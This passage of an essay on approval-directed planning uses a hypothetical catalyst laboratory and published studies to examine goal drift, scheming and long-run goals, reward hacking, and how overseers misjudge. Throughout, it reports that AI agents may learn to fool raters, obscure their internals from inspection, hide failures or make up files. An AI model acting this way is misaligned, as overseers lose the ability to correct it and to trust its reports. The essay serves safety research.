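This stops the regress, but the result depends on how the system got its rules. If training selected them because they made predictions more accurate, it has shaped the planner's inner workings for accuracy, whatever its designers call them. In a 2014 essay, Christiano doubted that anyone could get an approval-directed agent from a search that treats candidate systems as black boxes and tests only their behaviour. He later withdrew that conclusion and made this setting a research priority. It applies to planners built from large neural networks, whose developers choose the training signal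 but don't write the rules.

Hubinger assessed a closely related proposal, approval-based amplification, in which developers train a model to maximize the approval of a person who can consult the model while judging. He calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by some fixed standard, and non-myopic if it chooses by the output's consequences. Since approval rewards a single step, he judged the proposal "entirely compatible with a myopic agent". He added that developers who could verify that such a model was myopic could use the method to produce approval-directed agents.

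Compatibility is a weak property, though, because the same training also directly rewards fooling the overseer. Hubinger thought this could make a model more likely to deceive and to hide facts. If the overseer's rating also depended on an inspection of the model's internals, the model might learn to obscure them. A laboratory should therefore keep the results of any checks on its planner out of the ratings used to train it.

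Hubinger also found it hard to guarantee that approval-based amplification trains for the right thing. Perfect imitation training would approach a large tree of people consulting one another, and people can decide how its members behave. Approval training instead puts a model between each person and the next, and each model has an incentive to game the ratings it was trained to earn. But he allowed that a model trained for approval might give the overseer more helpful information, making her better at catching problems.

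### The project record and the loop that acts on it

A planner without any lasting aim can keep a project on course by rereading the record at each step. The record shows that the cell needs repair, and the loop around the planner prompts it for the next step, so it proposes a repair. This is harmless as long as the aims are written in plain language and the overseer can change them. It is worrying when an old entry keeps affecting the work after the reason for it no longer applies, or when the record influences the planner in ways its readers can't see, as the tone of the summaries did in the loan experiment.

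There is some evidence that language models get their direction by rereading. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen coding model as it wrote programs with two to four parts, such as checking a list for palindromes. They looked at attention heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from earlier text. From the outputs of 122 of these heads, they could usually get a description in words of the program's next part before the model began writing it. When they inserted the same outputs into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model carried out the same operation there about 87% of the time on average.

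The signal for the current part lasted while the model wrote that part, which was puzzling because this kind of network can pass information from word to word through only a fixed number of layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task, compares it with the progress visible in the text, and works on what is left, rather than carrying the goal forward. When they changed what the attention heads read from the task description halfway through one part, the model switched to a different part.

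The loop can also supply persistence that the model lacks. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents jobs that required a set number of distinct, valid items, and the agents often stopped too soon or submitted duplicates. On one type of job, standard control programs completed none of the tasks, while a program that tracked unfinished work completed between 25% and 50%. Someone who saw only the finished jobs might credit the model with persistence that came from the control program.

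Records can also misdirect a project. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term goal drift for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. A common example is a checking agent that rejects results which already meet the task's goal, because its job is to accept only answers beyond doubt. In the catalyst project, "identify the impurity" could come to dominate in the same way if nobody recorded why the impurity mattered to the project.

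### Dispositions from before approval training

Developers will probably build a planner from a language model that has already had extensive other training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks that MONA training does not directly encourage. Many dispositions are harmless or welcome, such as keeping tidy notes. The worrying ones are aims that extend beyond the project, such as remaining in use or gaining control of equipment, particularly if the model would conceal them.

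Ngo thought that by the time a model could understand and tamper with its own training, its goals would already be largely settled, though he called this argument very speculative. If he is right, short-sighted training on approval would come too late to prevent those goals from forming.

Approval training might even encourage long-run goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond an episode, the stretch of work over which training counts rewards. His argument also covers training on short episodes designed to induce long-term optimization. MONA's episodes are in effect one step long, but its ratings reward steps for their distant benefits, so his concern could apply to it.

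Stubbornness is easy to mistake for a long-run goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared language models with people on a task in which people are known to stick with a goal long after a better one is available. OpenAI's GPT-5 stuck with its current goal even more than people did, and completed fewer goals on average as a result. A planner with that habit would keep testing gases for too long, but it wouldn't necessarily do anything clever to make sure the tests continued.

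### Four checks

To tell these sources apart, an overseer has to change something and see what the planner does, because reading a list of sensible proposals isn't enough. The table gives four such changes. Two have clear precedents in published experiments, one has partial precedents, and one is a proposal.

| Change | Expected if the planner follows the overseer and the record | Possible sign of a long-run goal | Status |
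|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the aim midway | Work towards the old aim stops | The planner finds new routes to the old aim | Published precedents |
| Say that a disfavoured step would raise later ratings | Its proposals stay the same | It proposes that step more often | Proposal |
| Replace the planner with a fresh copy that sees only the record | The copy continues the recorded plan | The copy pursues something the record doesn't mention | Published precedents |
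| Alter an early detail and trace later choices | Choices change only where the overseer's ratings would | Choices change in ways that favour some later result | Partial precedents |

The published experiments show how to run these checks and what can confound the results, but they tested language-model agents that were instructed to pursue goals, not approval-directed planners.

#### Withdrawing the aim

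In week six the laboratory decides to stop looking for the cause of the lost activity and to write a report on the leak instead. The overseer changes the aim in the record and rates proposals against the new aim. If the planner has been taking its direction from her and the record, it should propose work on the report and cancel any gas tests that are still running.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested something similar with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. In one setting, the researchers gave an agent the overall goal of reducing emissions but told it to pursue profit first, until the fund met a set condition. The agent then had to notice this and switch to reducing emissions. All four models drifted further from the overall goal after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly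 drifted after 64.

The agents mostly drifted by leaving things as they were. They bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the old ones. A laboratory running this check should therefore look at standing orders and reserved equipment as well as new proposals.

An agent that keeps pursuing an old goal may only be repeating its earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replaced replies. They concluded that agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

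In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Models from the GPT and Gemini families switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, whereas the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. Menon and colleagues could not say whether the models that kept pursuing profit had missed the change or decided to ignore it.

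If the planner in the catalyst laboratory keeps proposing gas tests, the overseer can shorten the weeks of gas tests in the record to a single line and try again. If the proposals stop, the planner was probably copying the pattern. If they continue, she can refuse them. If the planner then repeats the same proposal, it has a habit. If it gives a new reason for the same tests, such as "calibration for the leak report", that is much better evidence of a goal.

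The new instruction also has to be clear. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the goal applied to stocks the fund already held.

#### Offering higher ratings later

This check tests whether the planner considers ratings beyond the current step. Suppose it usually proposes the leak test and almost never the easier activity test. The overseer adds a note to the record saying that if the project adopts the easier test, a colleague who marks everything two points higher will rate all remaining steps. She runs the planner many times both with and without the note, and compares how often it proposes the easier test.

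The note has to offer higher ratings for a reason the overseer herself wouldn't value. If it said only that later steps would earn higher ratings, a planner might reasonably infer that the easier test improves the project, so an increase would prove nothing. A control note could say that the same generous colleague will take over whichever step the planner chooses.

By Theorem 3.1, MONA gives a planner no training incentive to control later ratings, so a planner trained that way should ignore the note. If it starts to propose the easier test, it has learned or kept some concern for its future scores. If the planner works by predicting ratings, the overseer can also check those predictions. If the easier test still has the lowest predicted rating and the planner chooses it anyway, the choice depends on something other than predicted approval.

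The absence of a change is weaker evidence. A planner with a long-run goal might not care about ratings, so the overseer should try other offers, such as more equipment time or a longer project. The planner might also recognize the note as a test. She can make that less likely by putting the information where such news would normally appear, such as the staff schedule.

#### Starting again with a fresh copy

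The laboratory stops the planner in week six and gives the project record to a new copy, without the old planner's working notes or conversation. If the copy can continue the project sensibly, the record was enough to direct it. If it can't, the old planner relied on something missing from the record. That may be harmless, such as a half-finished analysis, but the overseer needs to know what it was.

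A fresh copy has the same dispositions as the original, so this check can't show that the model lacks a goal of its own. Repeating the handover with a different model helps. If both models continue in the same direction, that direction more likely comes from the record.

Menon and colleagues found that an agent can pick up a bad direction from a record as well as a good one. The models they tested, except GPT-4o-mini, kept to the profit goal almost perfectly over 30 steps of pressure to abandon it. They then had these models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. Several others seemed to identify the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively.

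In tests by Arike and colleagues, GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work than when it continued its own, and Sonnet did worse when it continued GPT-4o mini's, although most of the individual differences were not statistically significant. So a project can persistently pursue the wrong goal even if no model working on it has that as a settled goal.

In these handovers, the new model received the full history of the old one's actions. A catalyst record that held only findings, reasons and the current plan would give a copy fewer old actions to imitate. To check for hidden influence, the laboratory can also have someone rewrite the record in their own words before the handover. If the copy then makes different proposals from the same facts, the original wording was influencing its proposals in a way the overseer hadn't noticed.

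#### Changing an early detail

The laboratory can start two versions of the catalyst project from records that differ only in a week-one entry about whether an outside team or the project's own workers will run the final activity test. It gives both planners the same worker results and compares what they propose each week.

Some differences would be innocent. For example, the planner might suggest preparing samples in the form that the outside team needs, and the overseer would approve. To check whether a difference is innocent, she can rate the differing proposals using the planner's stated reasons, without seeing which version each proposal came from. It would be more worrying if the planner proposed changing the activity test only when its own workers were going to run it, while the overseer rated that proposal low in both versions. The entry would then be affecting the planner's choices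 through the final score.

Next, to trace how the entry affects the planner's proposals, the laboratory restores the original entry in week six, along with any later notes that depended on it, and continues the project. If the proposals return to normal, the planner was taking its direction from the text. If they don't, even though the two records now match, something outside the record must still be causing the difference, perhaps the planner's working notes or something it learned during the project.

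Farquhar and colleagues used the first half of this method when they changed only the nationality in a loan application and watched the decision. Sen Sharma and colleagues did something closer to the second half inside a model, where they redirected its work by changing what it read from the task. If their account is right, restoring the record should restore the planner's proposals. But their tasks were short programs with stated goals, and models of the size they studied did not robustly pursue a goal around obstacles. A stronger planner with weeks of notes may behave differently.

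## What goes wrong when the overseer judges badly

Christiano thought approval-directed systems would "fail gracefully". He imagined Hugh, the overseer, becoming so apathetic that he gave each proposed action only a superficial look. Christiano expected the resulting agent to be listless rather than to pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values with great energy, and he expected people to notice soon. He argued that a system with a slightly wrong goal is worse because it has a reason to work against its users and hide the problem from them.

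In the catalyst laboratory, an apathetic overseer might give every step six out of ten. The planner would then propose whatever it already tended to propose, perhaps one repeat measurement after another, until someone asked why the project was making no progress. That would waste some weeks but do little other harm.

The outcome is different if her careless ratings follow a pattern, because the planner can learn it. Suppose she skims, and gives eight to short, confident proposals and four to long ones full of doubts. Training then teaches the planner to write short, confident proposals whether or not the steps are any good. The planner isn't hostile, and it stays active, so the project looks busy and nobody has an obvious reason to ask questions.

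Christiano made an exception for an overseer who deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake. He was thinking of designers who accidentally specify the wrong overseer. If that overseer wanted to keep its influence, it would approve only actions that looked reasonable to the people who could replace it. He considered this unlikely, because a botched description of Hugh probably won't describe another intelligent being. Deliberate concealment is easier to imagine in an ordinary organization. If the person who rates the steps earns a bonus when the catalyst passes its test, she has a reason to approve both an easier test and a bland note about it in the project record.

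Graceful failure also requires that no single approval cause lasting damage. An overseer can later make up for approving a week of unproductive work, but not for approving a step that cracks a measuring cell.

### Five ways to judge badly

A weak overseer is one whose ratings often differ from what a careful, informed judge would give. An overseer can misjudge because they are inattentive, ignorant of the field, open to persuasion, inconsistent or able to foresee only some of the consequences, and each weakness tends to produce a different failure.

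An inattentive overseer knows enough to judge the step but doesn't look closely. She would object to the easier activity test if she noticed it, but it is fourth in a list of routine jobs. This usually results in an occasional bad step among many good ones.

An overseer who doesn't know the field can read every line and still judge badly. She may mark down the leak test because she doesn't see why a leak would matter, or approve a data analysis that discards the wrong samples because she doesn't notice the fault.

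Ignorance can also change what the overseer rates. Lindner told Filan that people may rely more on a numerical score and less on their own understanding as an agent moves into situations they don't understand. An overseer who can't follow the chemistry can still read the activity figure. If she starts to approve whatever seems likely to raise it, the planner will have much the same incentives as if it were trained on the final result.

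If an overseer is open to persuasion, her rating depends on how well the planner argues for a step. Training then produces a planner that is better at arguing than at choosing experiments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI system's answer was accurate. It also cites evidence that people prefer and trust models that are quicker to agree with them than other people would be. Those studies looked at conversations rather than research proposals, but a planner that has to explain a leak test writes the same kind of text.

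The overseer who switched treatments every three steps and finished none was judging inconsistently. Inconsistent judgment also gives a bad proposal repeated chances to be approved. Suppose the overseer would reject the easier test on nine days out of ten but rate it highest on the tenth, when she is in a hurry. If the planner includes it among the candidates every week for twelve weeks, the chance that she picks it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. This can happen even if the planner isn't scheming, since an easier test may be an obvious suggestion.

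### Seeing the good result but not the bad path

An overseer with partial foresight can judge worse than one who foresees less. Filan compared three overseers, each considering a step that will let the AI system hack its reward later. The first doesn't see that the step will lead to a high score, so she has no special reason to approve it. The second correctly predicts the high score but doesn't see how it will come about, so she rates the step highly. The third sees both the high score and the hack behind it, and disapproves.

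The overseer who approved of an intoxicating chemical because she foresaw that she would give it a thumbs up was in this middle position. Filan also described an AI system that sets up an unusual corporate structure. The overseer thinks it through and correctly predicts large profits, but doesn't realize that they will come from something she would object to.

His hardest case is an AI system that hands the work to another optimizer, such as a computer program, a company or a person with a target to meet. The overseer can tell that the optimizer will probably meet its target, but not how, because she can't predict each of its choices. In the catalyst project, the planner might propose an automated search for the test conditions that give the most reliable results. The overseer reads this as a plan to reduce measurement error and expects more samples to pass. The search settles on short runs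 at low temperature, in which almost any catalyst passes.

Lindner replied that in that case the overseer has brought the final reward forward, because by approving the optimizer she has declared in advance that anything which serves its target is good. He agreed that developers have to keep this kind of advance endorsement out of the approval signal, but said his team had no general way to do so. Filan considered forbidding the overseer to approve new optimizers, but thought the rule would be hard to apply because so many things count as optimizers. He said that even talking to friends is a bit like making one.

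Lindner and Filan differed on how much this matters. Lindner thought most overseers would be at one end or the other, and he struggled to think of a plausible person who predicts the future very well and still misses the bad path. He accepted that a prediction market could be in the middle. Filan didn't claim the middle was common, only that it depended on where the approval came from.

Lindner may be too optimistic about research projects. Forecasting that a team will reach its target is often easier than saying how. An experienced manager may have learned that projects tend to succeed when they revise their methods halfway, without knowing why. Heath gives a scientific version of the problem. If an overseer rates experiments by their statistical significance, an automated researcher can learn to collect data selectively, stop when the results look good and rewrite the hypothesis to fit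 them.

An overseer can protect herself by refusing to approve any success she can't explain, but then she will reject some good steps. Filan pointed out that if a simulator predicts excellent results from an odd business plan, a sceptical overseer may reject a plan that would have worked. Heath likewise warns that an overseer who checks only whether researchers followed their registered plan may be so strict that they can't discover anything.

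### How errors grow with search and with time

In the earlier table of ratings for the catalyst steps, the leak test (B) scored 0.7 and the easier activity test (C) scored 0.4. If the overseer rates B correctly but overrates C by more than 0.3, C will score higher. How likely this is, and how much harm it does, depends on the kind of error she makes.

Suppose the errors in her ratings of B and C are random and independent, and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. She will then rate C above B in about 14% of comparisons. But a policy that learns from many such ratings learns roughly from their averages, which are still 0.7 for B and 0.4 for C, so random errors slow its training without changing which step it should prefer.

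Now suppose she likes saving time and always overrates easier tests by 0.35. C's average rating becomes 0.75, and more training only makes the planner more likely to choose it. Christiano's claim is therefore much more convincing for random errors than for errors that consistently favour one kind of step.

Random errors do more harm when a planner searches for the highest predicted rating. Suppose the planner correctly rates B at 0.7 and compares it with many candidates that, like C, are really worth 0.4. The candidates' predicted ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

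| Bad candidates | Largest error, on average | Highest rating among them, on average | Chance that at least one beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 0.55 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations | 0.65 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations | 0.72 | 74% |

The ratings are equally accurate in every row. A planner that considers ten bad ideas will almost always choose the leak test, but one that considers a thousand will usually choose a bad idea that looks better. A wide search may also turn up a step that is really better than B, so less search is not necessarily best. The benefit of a wider search depends on how accurate the ratings are.

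In practice, variations on the easier test will share much of their error, so the largest error will grow more slowly than in the table. But if the shared error is more than 0.3, the first candidate the planner considers will beat B, so it doesn't need a thousand.

Errors also accumulate as a project goes on. If the overseer has a 2% chance of approving a bad step each time, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that she approves at least one in n steps is

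1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If an overseer has an independent 2% chance of approving a bad step at each point in a project, the chance that she approves at least one is about 22% over twelve steps and 87% over a hundred. To keep that chance below 10% over a hundred steps, she could approve a bad step only about once in a thousand steps.

Many of those mistakes will be harmless, because rating one step at a time gives the overseer a chance to notice and repair them. If she later undoes nine out of ten, the chance that a hundred-step project contains a lasting mistake falls from 87% to 18%. She can only catch mistakes that leave some trace in the record.

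A hack that needs several bad approvals is much less likely, as long as the overseer's mistakes are independent. If it needs three particular mistakes, each with a 2% chance, the probability is 0.02³, or eight in a million. Turner's case for approval relied on this kind of independence, which Ngo denied. An overseer who likes quick tests will probably like a shorter run, a smaller sample and a missing hot stage, so her three mistakes would have the same cause and wouldn't be independent.

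### Random errors in the gridworld

In Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well when the approval had random errors, presumably because a longer horizon let the real reward for pushing in a box outweigh some of the errors. Even with large errors, the agent still avoided the camera hack at some horizons.

This supports Christiano's claim, since bad approval mostly made the agent worse at its task. But it also suggests how bad approval could lead to a hack indirectly. A developer who sees the agent accomplishing little may lengthen its horizon to improve it, until the agent learns to block the camera. Noisier approval narrows the range of horizons at which the agent is useful but does not hack. The researchers could tell where to stop because they knew what a hack looked like, but a laboratory that watched only the score would see it keep rising after the hacking began.

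Approval can also be incomplete without being noisy. In the loan experiment, the summary's rating covered only mentions of nationality, yet the agent still made good decisions. An overseer who judges only one aspect of a step may therefore be good enough, if the planner handles the other aspects well without being taught.

None of these raters preferred the hack itself. In the gridworld, the added errors were as likely to lower the rating for blocking the camera as to raise it. An overseer with a slight but consistent preference for blocking the camera would be a harder test.

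### Learned ratings

A real laboratory couldn't calculate exact approval, and would probably train a model on examples of good and bad steps instead. When Heath tested such a model, even the best run produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, but none returned to the camera hack, so at first sight the failure looks graceful.

The agents had very little training, though. Even Heath's longest runs lasted only 3,072 steps, about 0.3% as long as the original runs. The best run had an average return of −0.363. If Heath counted rewards as the original experiment did, an agent that wandered around for all 50 steps of an episode would score −0.5, so the best run was only a little better than that.

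Heath asks whether the ratings kept the agent from hacking or were too weak to teach it any coherent behaviour. The learned overseer was made of simple statistical classifiers, and the best run used a dataset of only 512 samples. Heath expects longer training could produce either an agent that does its job or one that hacks, and both results would be informative.

The 11.9% figure is also uncertain. Most settings had a single run, from one random starting point, and the software can give different results even from the same one. Heath reported the best of several settings, so a typical one probably did worse. Heath also used AI agents for some of the work and recommends that someone else rerun the published commands.

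### How people judge plans

Research on people who use AI assistants gives a better idea of how real overseers behave. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people, recruited online, who used an assistant for six everyday jobs, including exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to write a plan for each job and then carry it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed.

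The researchers divided people into four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plan before the assistant started, one could approve or change each action as it came up, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to lead to the right result.

People's trust in a plan had almost nothing to do with whether it was correct. On average across the two groups that couldn't edit, people trusted about 87% of the correct plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. He and colleagues counted a judgement as right if a person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Across all groups and jobs, people were right half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan without reading it. On the flawed plans alone, they were right between 3% and 27% of the time, depending on the job and the group.

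Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes more reasonable than it sounds. The plan for paying a credit card bill counted as flawed, but the assistant still got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency job is clearer evidence of bad judgement. Its plan put two exchanges into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so one exchange never happened. A tutorial had explained this rule to everyone, yet at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, and the job failed every time.

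Letting people change the plan raised the success rate on the currency job only from zero to between 10% and 13%. People also edited the three good plans and, on average, made each one worse. On the alarm job, the share of correct results fell from about 92% to 78%. An overseer who can't tell a good plan from a bad one may do as much damage by interfering as by approving everything.

Checking each action worked better on the trip to Japan. That plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people approve or change each action raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%, which is some evidence for rating steps instead of whole plans. Still, more than three quarters of those people ended up with the wrong result, even though the mistake was on the screen and they could compare it with the request. Taking part in both the planning and the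 execution was also more mentally demanding. Averaged over all six jobs, checking each action made people no better at telling whether the assistant had succeeded.

People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at that, with a correlation of about −0.2. They also trusted the assistant more, so familiarity may have made them less careful.

These participants were not research supervisors, and they worked in a simulation with nothing really at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. A chemist responsible for an expensive cell should judge plans better. However, nobody had trained this assistant to win approval. Its flawed plans were convincing by accident, and training it on these participants' ratings would reward plans for being convincing.

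### Approving the plan and trusting the work

People with more expertise take shortcuts too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise AI coding agents. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and twelve worked for the same company as the researchers.

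Some overseers were very careful. One read and approved every line of code because colleagues would expect that person to know exactly how it worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Hardly any watched an agent while it worked, preferring to plan with it beforehand and review the result afterwards.

When they reviewed the result, several of them assumed the agent had followed its plan, and judged the work by the quality of the plan. Some also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The catalyst overseer could make the same mistakes. She approves "test the cell for a leak", sees a later entry that reports no leak, and assumes that the workers ran the test she had in mind. If they logged the pressure for ten minutes instead of a day, the next rating will rest on an inadequate test, even though she was right to approve the step.

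The developers had reasons for taking shortcuts. Agents produced a lot of code, and people understood it less well than code they had written themselves. When a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also change other parts, so the developer had to review everything again. Agents' explanations were not always reliable either. One developer estimated that about 10% of the time, an agent gave the wrong reason for something it had done, and sounded just as confident as when it was right.

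Dhanorkar and colleagues' 17 interviews show that knowing the field doesn't stop people from taking shortcuts when a full review would use up much of the time the agent saves. The interviews can't show how common these shortcuts are, and the study didn't measure how many faults they let through.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents hid their failures by giving unsupported results, replacing sources they couldn't find, or making up files. In approval-directed planning, a false result can't raise the rating of the step that produced it, because the overseer rates each step before the agent takes it. But the false result can enter the project record and mislead even a careful overseer about all the later steps.

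### Tired overseers and the planners they train

A person who approves one request after another eventually stops paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They say that overseers are trying to get their own work done while also checking whether each action is accurate and safe and considering its possible consequences. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them.

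Besides getting tired, an overseer may lose skill. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the work, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when something unusual happens. An overseer who no longer runs leak tests may gradually lose the ability to recognise a suspicious pressure reading.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired overseers could also make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and may count an approval as a sign of success. If a tired overseer approves an explanation because it reads smoothly, training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give the next overseer even less to examine. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval and assume it means someone has checked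 the work.

MONA would interrupt only part of this loop. It does not reward a planner for tiring the overseer in week three to win easier approval in week four. But if she is already tired in week four, MONA will reinforce whatever a tired person rates highly. The planner's proposals can therefore become easier to approve and harder to judge, even though the planner has no incentive to tire her.

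This also limits Christiano's comparison between a careless overseer and a listless agent. He described an agent that predicts what an apathetic Hugh would say. In the loop Mitchell and colleagues describe, the ratings keep changing the agent, whose proposals in turn change how the overseer reads. A small preference for smooth explanations can grow in a way it wouldn't if the agent stayed the same.

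The loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on studies of automation, chatbots and coding assistants, but they didn't train an agent on tired people's ratings to test it. Their evidence that developers trust an agent's plan comes from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi worked on both papers, so the papers shouldn't count as independent findings.

"Approval-Directed Planning for Long Projects" considers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. It replies that people using a search engine only have to evaluate results, while people using an agent have to authorize actions and keep track of a plan. It also predicts that agents will improve too quickly for people to catch up.

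Better agents could also make careless approval harder to detect. Suppose only one in 200 of the catalyst planner's proposals is bad. At 40 subtasks a week, a bad one arrives about every five weeks. An overseer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.5% of the time, and her record will look almost the same as that of a colleague who checks every step.

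## Improving the overseer's judgement

To find out whether its overseer reads the proposals, a laboratory can plant some bad ones among them. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries. If the catalyst laboratory plants one a week, an overseer who approves everything will miss all four in the first month. An overseer who catches nine bad proposals in ten would have only a one in 10,000 chance of missing all four. The laboratory must make sure nobody carries out a planted proposal and the planner doesn't train on the overseer's rating of it.

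Canaries only measure the overseer's attention. To restore it, the laboratory has to change how the overseer works, and the easiest changes need no new AI.

### Changing how the person works

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty practices for keeping overseers alert and competent. The table applies five of them to the catalyst project.

| Practice | What the catalyst overseer does | Weakness it addresses | Cost |
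|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | Writes down her own choice of next step before opening the proposals | Openness to persuasion | A few minutes per rating |
| Reasoning probe | Answers "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before a major approval | Partial foresight | Slower approvals, and answers that may become routine |
| Breaks and shifts | Stops after a fixed time and hands over to a colleague | Inattention | More qualified staff |
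| Skill exercises | Runs a leak test herself once a month, without AI help | Fading knowledge of the field | Bench time |
| Role separation | Rates steps only if she gains nothing from a pass | A personal interest in approving | A second qualified person |

Some of these remedies can make another weakness worse. Changing overseers keeps them fresh, but each newcomer may imagine a different future for the project, which is how the twelve-step project ended with no finished tests. It may be better to rotate one person between tasks, such as rating proposals in the morning and working at the bench in the afternoon. With pre-commitment, an overseer who has written "repeat the measurement" is less likely to adopt the planner's argument without thinking, but she may also cling to her own idea when the planner proposes a leak test she hadn't thought of.

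The laboratory can also save her attention for difficult decisions by agreeing in advance which steps need no approval, such as repeating a measurement on a fresh sample. If 30 of the 40 weekly subtasks are exempt, she can spend four times as long on each of the other 10. But the planner shouldn't get a high rating for every exempt step, or it will learn to describe its proposals as routine.

Christiano suggested that an overseer who judges inconsistently could compare two steps instead of scoring each one. Suppose she tries to estimate how much each of two similar experiments will help the project over the next year. Both estimates will be large and uncertain, and most of the difference between them may be error. If she instead asks which experiment is better, much of that uncertainty is common to both and cancels. In his version, two agents propose competing steps, and one gains whatever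 the other loses. When neither agent can do better by changing its proposals, neither proposes a step that is clearly worse than another it could think of. This method requires someone to produce and read two proposals for each decision.

The evidence for these practices is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation, human-computer interaction and cognition, but they did not run a trial of their own, and a few of the practices are new suggestions. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Tracking how long overseers spend on each review could reveal that their attention is fading, but it is also workplace surveillance, and they could get around it by leaving a proposal open on their screens.

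In He and colleagues' experiment, having to approve each action made people no better overall at telling whether the assistant had succeeded, so adding more approval prompts is unlikely to help much by itself. Breaks, role separation, canaries and audits look more promising because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the moment of approval.

An alert overseer also needs to see what is happening and be able to change it. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four requirements: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing its actions, having real control over it, and intervening in time. For example, even a rested chemist won't discover that a leak test meant to last a day ran for only ten minutes if she can't open the workers' pressure logs.

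### Helping the overseer with earlier planners

Even a well-rested chemist can't judge a proposal she can't understand. To address this, Christiano proposed bootstrapping, in which a person helped by weaker approval-directed agents oversees a slightly stronger one. This relies on the idea that a weak agent with a long time to think can judge a somewhat smarter agent that decides quickly.

In the catalyst laboratory, the chemist would train the first planner on her own ratings. It might be a worse researcher than she is, but she could run many copies of it. If a second, slightly better planner proposed a leak test, one copy could search the record for earlier pressure readings while another looked for ways the test might mislead. With their help and a day to think, she could perhaps rate a proposal that the second planner produced in a minute. Copies of the second planner would then help her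 oversee a third. Christiano imagined this continuing until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limited the system's intelligence.

The same process can happen inside a single system. Hugh, the overseer, can consult Arthur, the agent, while rating a proposal. Arthur's advice is itself an action that Hugh can rate, again with Arthur's help. At first Arthur has learned from too few of Hugh's ratings to be much use, so the pair improve gradually. Arbital adds that Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer.

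Giving the overseer helpers addresses ignorance and, if the helpers can look further ahead than the person, partial foresight. If judging a step takes ten times as much computation as proposing it, judging every step multiplies the system's total computation by eleven. Judging one step in a hundred adds only 10%, but leaves the planner very few ratings to learn from. Helpers may also inherit the overseer's faults, because a first planner trained by someone who likes quick tests will probably favour them too.

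Bootstrapping also requires what Christiano called informed oversight, which means that the overseer must be able to get any information the planner has about how good its proposal is. He gave the example of an AI system that paints. To judge whether a picture is original, an overseer needs to know which other pictures influenced it. She can check the list if the system looked them up, but if its network memorized them in training, she would need new techniques to extract that information.

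The catalyst planner might have learned from thousands of logs that samples like those in batch 7 tend to be contaminated. The overseer doesn't know this and rates a proposal to use batch 7 highly because the samples are ready and will save a day. The planner then has no incentive to use what it has learned, since the proposal that ignores the contamination earns the better rating.

*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a post on the forum LessWrong, states the condition formally. Let U(y) be the true value of a proposal y and B(y) the overseer's rating. The incentives are right if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the planner, which roughly means that the planner can't predict how the rating is wrong. For batch 7, the planner can predict how the rating is wrong. As jessicat warned, an overseer may find it difficult to supervise another agent even if she is smarter.

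Greater intelligence doesn't protect the overseer from every argument either. A less intelligent planner can still find an argument that she has never met and can't answer in the time she has, just as a chess grandmaster can lose to a weaker player who has prepared an opening the grandmaster has never seen. Helpers can look for a reply, as the challenger does in Christiano's protocol, but they have to find it before she gives her rating.

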